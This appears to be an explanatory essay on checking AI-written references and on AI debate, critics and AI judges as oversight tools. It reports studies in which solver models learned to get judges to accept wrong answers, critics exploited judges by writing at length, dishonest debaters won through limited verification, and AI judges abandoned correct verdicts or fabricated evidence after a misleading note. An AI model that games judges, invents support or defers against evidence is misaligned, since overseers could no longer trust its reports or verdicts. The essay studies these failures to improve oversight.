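None of these experiments used specialists as judges, and no published debate experiment seems to have tested whether judges notice an invented source behind a true claim. Liu and colleagues told their debaters not to make up facts. Carro and colleagues required debaters assigned the false side to invent supporting evidence. For instance, one had to argue that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, while its opponent pointed to Concorde. But the invented evidence supported false claims, and judges weren't allowed to look anything up.

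The COVID-19 debates come closer to an ordinary review, because the debaters cited web pages. Rahman and colleagues supplied both reliable sources and misinformation, and used GPT-4o to expand the short extracts that a search engine returned. They tried to keep the expansions faithful to the sources, but a judge had no way to tell if an expansion was unfaithful.

The debaters also rarely challenged each other's reasoning. In classifications by two AI models, debaters presented conflicting evidence on 67% of claims but pointed out inconsistencies or fallacies on only 7% to 8%. A debater can win by offering a better source without saying that the opponent's source is fake.

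Even if an opponent exposes an invented source, the outcome may not change. Suppose that two AI systems debate whether lilies are poisonous to cats, and the one that says yes cites a study that doesn't exist. Its opponent points this out. A vet will still rule, correctly, that lilies are poisonous, and the reward will go to the system that invented the study. A cat owner who knows less may be so struck by the invention that they wrongly rule that lilies aren't poisonous. Neither verdict penalises the invention itself.

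In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on maths problems with a weaker AI as judge. One copy of the model solved the problem, and another tried to persuade the judge that the solution was wrong. This critic received less reward the more often the judge accepted the solution. Without a critic, the solver gradually learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers. Adding the critic raised the solver's peak accuracy slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%, and kept its accuracy high for much longer.

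But the judge ruled only on whether the final answer was right, so a solver that reached the right answer through a false step could still earn the full reward. Critics also learned to exploit the judge by writing at length. In early trials they won almost every time, until the researchers limited them to 150 words.

The judge could rule separately on whether each cited source exists and matches the report's description of it. This would give the opponent a reason to expose invented support even when the claim is true. One system would defend the references and the other would attack them. If the attacker says that a particular study doesn't exist, the judge can look up that study instead of picking four of 40 at random. The attacker may also say this of real studies, but the judge can check each false accusation with one look-up.

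The judge still has to check whether an accusation is true. *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about the experiments on code and logic, recommends finding out whether the judge responds to criticism by checking the claim or just takes the critic's word for it. A specialist who believes an accusation because it came from the AI that usually wins is still trusting an AI without checking.

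Checking only a few statements can also mislead a judge. In *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, AI systems debated questions about fictional countries before an AI judge that couldn't read the countries' descriptions but could ask another model whether particular statements were true. The dishonest side won 1.9% of the debates when the judge could ask no questions, 9.4% when it could ask two, 5.3% when it could ask five, and none of the 39 debates when it could ask 20.

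In many of the new mistakes, the model answering the questions had wrongly rejected something the honest side said. In others, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest side and then trusted that side's whole case. These were small models in an artificial task, but people could easily do the same. For example, a reviewer might look up one of 40 references, find that it exists and approve the other 39, even though one real reference is little evidence about the rest.

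## Handing the checks to machines

A program can look up all 40 references in a paper, and it won't skip one just because the conclusion seems right. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, 2026) puts the cost of scanning one conference's papers at about four cents each.

Reference checkers differ in detail, but most follow roughly these steps:

1. The program extracts the reference list and splits each entry into title, authors, year, venue and any identifier, such as a DOI.
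2. It searches several databases of published work for the title.
3. It compares the entry with the closest record it finds.
4. If the entry has an identifier, it checks that the identifier leads to the same work. This catches the working links to other papers that Ansari found at NeurIPS.
5. It passes entries that match and sends the rest to a person.

For the third step, Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, gives each entry a score out of 100:

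score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. Naser treats a score of 80 or more as a confirmed match, 65 to 79 as a probable match and anything lower as an invented reference. An entry with a real title, the right year and entirely wrong authors would score exactly 80 and pass. When Naser had an AI model search the web for 75 of the references classed as invented, it found that eight were real.

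The people who take over at the last step also need a rule. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), an audit of computational linguistics papers, counted a reference as invented only if the checkers found no such work, or if at least two details, such as the authors and the venue, were wrong. A rule like this protects authors who made one honest mistake.

### How often the programs are wrong

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found faults in 33, including wrong titles, wrong identifiers and works they couldn't trace.

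| Tool | Faulty references flagged (of 33) | Valid references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one faulty reference, but flagged half of the valid ones. Badalova and Mayr blame errors in reading PDFs, incomplete records and gaps in the databases. HalRef is designed for papers in one conference's format, which may explain some of its false alarms.

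A test that contains only fakes can't reveal this problem. The checker in *Hallucination Detector* (2026) flagged 94 of the 100 invented references from NeurIPS, but a program that flagged every reference would have flagged all 100.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) describes a larger test with 2,526 entries, of which 1,036 were real and most of the rest were altered versions of real ones. Some AI models judged the entries from memory, and they wrongly flagged between 5% and 70% of the real ones. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, wrongly flagged 41% of real entries from memory and 48% when it could search databases. It tended to flag an entry as soon as one database had no match.

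Suppose three databases each lack 5% of real papers, and the gaps are unrelated. A checker that flags anything missing from at least one database will flag 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of real papers. One that flags only papers missing from all three will flag 0.05³, or about one in 8,000. In practice the gaps are related, because an obscure report is likely to be missing from every database, but requiring several failed searches should still reduce the number of real papers flagged.

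Kim and colleagues got their best results by using a program with fixed rules to settle the clear cases and an AI model with search tools to examine the rest. Together, the two checkers caught 99.0% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real entries. These results are probably close to the best one could hope for, since the researchers had developed the rule-based program alongside the test.

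### Why a small false-alarm rate matters

Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central are invented. At that rate, a million references would include 2,700 invented ones and 997,300 real ones. The table applies three of the error rates from Kim and colleagues' test to these references, and adds a hypothetical checker that wrongly flags only one real reference in a thousand.

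| Checker | Invented references caught | Real references flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 2,610 | 476,700 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 from memory | 2,470 | 160,600 | 1.5% |
| Two-stage checker | 2,670 | 36,900 | 7% |
| Imaginary checker | 2,670 | 1,000 | 73% |

Even the two-stage checker would raise about 14 false alarms for every invented reference it caught. But at five minutes each, people would need about 3,300 hours to check the references it flagged, compared with 83,000 hours to check all one million.

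False alarms do more harm when an organisation treats a flag as proof. If a checker wrongly flags 3.7% of real references, and its mistakes are unrelated to each other, a paper with 40 sound references has a 78% chance of at least one false flag. With the imaginary checker, the chance is still about 4%. In practice, the mistakes probably cluster in certain papers, such as those that cite many foreign works. Fewer authors would then face a false accusation, but some would face several.

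Error rates can also change without notice. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7% of real entries when Kim and colleagues tested it in May 2026 and 15% when they repeated the test in September. Most of the models also flagged real papers far more often when the papers were published after the models were trained. An organisation that relies on such a checker should retest it regularly with references known to be real.

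Fewer fakes would reach the checkers if writing tools verified their own sources. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch gave three AI models a tool that tests whether a web address works and, if not, whether the Internet Archive has saved a copy. The models could replace bad links before they answered. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and to under 1% for the other two. But the tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of addresses, often because a site blocked automated visits. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, found that dedicated academic search tools almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each one. He warns that they still sometimes cite real papers for claims those papers don't support.

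### Existence, support and strength of evidence

A reference can fail in three ways. The source may not exist, it may not say what the report claims, or it may say so but be poor evidence for the conclusion.

Programs are most useful for the first check, because they can settle most cases by searching databases. The remaining cases are mainly clerical work for a person with patience and good access to libraries. A specialist may know where to find an obscure report, but this check doesn't require judging whether the report's findings are true.

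For the second check, a program has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a tool that does this for a whole manuscript in a median of 11 minutes. On real manuscripts, its verdicts agreed with the reference verdicts 71% of the time. If the reference verdicts were right, the tool would misjudge about 12 of 40 cited claims. Only about six of the 40 would contain an error at the rate of quotation errors that Mogull found. The tool can still save time by locating the passage, which most reviewers in Fang and colleagues' survey found difficult. But it needs the full text, and many articles are behind paywalls. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a short guide to checking student dissertations, also describes current tools as unreliable at catching real sources cited for the wrong claims and recommends them only for spot checks.

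None of these tools performs the third check. Suppose a real study reports higher attendance after schools introduced uniforms, and an AI report describes it correctly. The study may still be weak evidence if the same schools also began fining parents for absences. An AI model may well point this out, but no database can confirm whether the objection matters. Someone has to know how schools work and what other studies found, so a specialist's time is most valuable here, though the specialist's own opinion also has the most influence.

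### What conferences now require

Conferences have begun to run automated checks, which sometimes raise false alarms. ICLR (2026) checked every submission's references against several databases and a web search, and reports a "significant false positive rate". For example, the system flagged references to real papers whose foreign titles the submitting authors had translated into English. Senior reviewers therefore examined the flags, and the programme chairs then rechecked them all, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference and let authors appeal.

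In 2026, reviewers for ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics, noticed many invented references in submitted papers, which shows that people can catch them. But a final automated check, with results confirmed by human experts, found more in over 100 papers that ACL had already accepted. ACL rejected those papers too, and later decided that the authors would have to resubmit them in the normal way.

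The preprint server arXiv bans authors for a year if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check an AI's output, according to a statement quoted by FlowingData (2026). After the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will. Such evidence includes invented references and leftover comments from the AI, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). Research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on so many papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

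NeurIPS's 2026 reviewing guidelines make authors responsible for verifying citations. Under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, each paper must include a section disclosing how the authors used AI, and a substantial AI-generated falsehood may lead to rejection. These rules give authors a stronger reason to check, but don't show a reviewer how well the authors checked.

ICLR also has a rule for reviewers that resembles commit-first review. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses AI to write or edit a review to also submit the original assessment they wrote themselves. The conference can then compare the reviewer's own opinion with the final text, but the policy doesn't require reviewers to look up any references.

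### Critics that point out faults

An AI critic reads a piece of work and lists possible faults for a person to consider. In 2024, OpenAI trained an early one called CriticGPT to review computer programs. People inserted mistakes into AI-written code and described them, which gave the researchers a record of what the critic should find. McAleese and colleagues reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that CriticGPT caught more mistakes than paid human reviewers did, but also flagged mistakes that weren't there. People working with the critic found about as many real mistakes as it did alone, and flagged fewer nonexistent ones.

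As in a debate, a specific complaint gives a reviewer who agrees with the report a reason to look. But every false complaint takes time to check, and a reviewer who has dismissed ten of them may ignore the eleventh.

Asking a critic to think again can add more false complaints than real ones. In a preliminary test for *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) showed an AI model 30 pairs of programs, one version with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired. Working alone, the model judged both versions correctly in 10 pairs. When the researchers gave it notes from another program and asked it to reconsider its verdicts in light of any concerns, it got 9 pairs right. It changed seven verdicts, five of them to flag repaired code as flawed.

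In their main experiment, Liu and Gao tested the effect of wrong notes by running 16,572 audits with 11 configurations of AI models. Some notes contained false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others contained false warnings that an existing check was missing. False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same code. False warnings never significantly lowered accuracy.

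A false warning is easier to disprove than a false assurance. A model that reads that a check is missing can look for it and find it, but has less reason to look if it reads that the check is present. Similarly, a program that wrongly marks an invented reference "verified" could give experts less reason to look it up.

Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. It worked better to have a model verify each note against the code in a separate request and then show it which notes had failed. On 300 new pairs, this raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which could be due to chance.

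### AI judges that give up a correct verdict

Developers increasingly use AI models to judge the work of other AI systems. These judges can run code, open files and query databases, so they can examine the evidence directly. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether that access protects them from a misleading hint.

Researchers had four AI models judge whether other AI systems had completed tasks such as repairing software or moving a database. Each model judged each task three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process but added a sentence saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. In the worst case, this false sentence overturned 40% of a model's correct verdicts.

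In one example, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived safely, then still marked the work as a failure. In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude models likewise investigated, reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it to agree with the note. In other cases, the judges stopped investigating too early or invented evidence for their new verdict, so an AI checker can itself produce fabricated support.

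The Claude models reversed correct verdicts slightly more often when they took more steps to investigate, though harder tasks may have caused both. They reversed about one correct verdict in ten even after a hint from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work.

Brown and colleagues call this confirmation bias because the judge reads the note first and then interprets the evidence to fit it. But the note always contradicted the verdict the judge had reached without it, so the reversals also resemble doctors deferring to a wrong AI. The experiment didn't test notes that support a mistake the judge would have made anyway. A judge given such a note would be closer to a specialist who agrees with a flawed report, and would presumably have even less reason to reconsider.

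Notes with the right verdict corrected 30% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong verdicts, while false notes overturned 18% of its correct ones. A one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts cut the harmful reversals to 5%, but also cut the helpful ones to 12%.

These figures give a rough idea of when to pass on an earlier verdict. Let *x* be the share of disagreements in which the earlier reviewer is right and the judge, working alone, would be wrong. Passing on the verdict changes the judge's accuracy in those cases by

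0.30*x* − 0.18(1 − *x*)

This is positive when *x* is above 37.5%. If each side is right half the time, the judge gains six percentage points. But it still gets 44% of the disagreements wrong, and nobody learns that the two sides disagreed.

An organisation can avoid this by hiding the earlier verdict from the AI judge, as a forensic laboratory does with a blind verifier, and comparing the two verdicts. A person can then examine every disagreement. This takes people more time, but it preserves the information a second opinion is supposed to provide.

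The wording of the request matters too. Brown and colleagues found that telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a note that there was a fault influenced it far more than asking it to check for that fault. A reference checker should therefore get the reference, the sentence that cites it and the source, with a neutral question about whether they match. The request need not mention that a professor has approved the report or that another program has marked the entry as verified.

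To judge whether a study is good evidence for a conclusion, a checker needs the conclusion but not information about who believes it.
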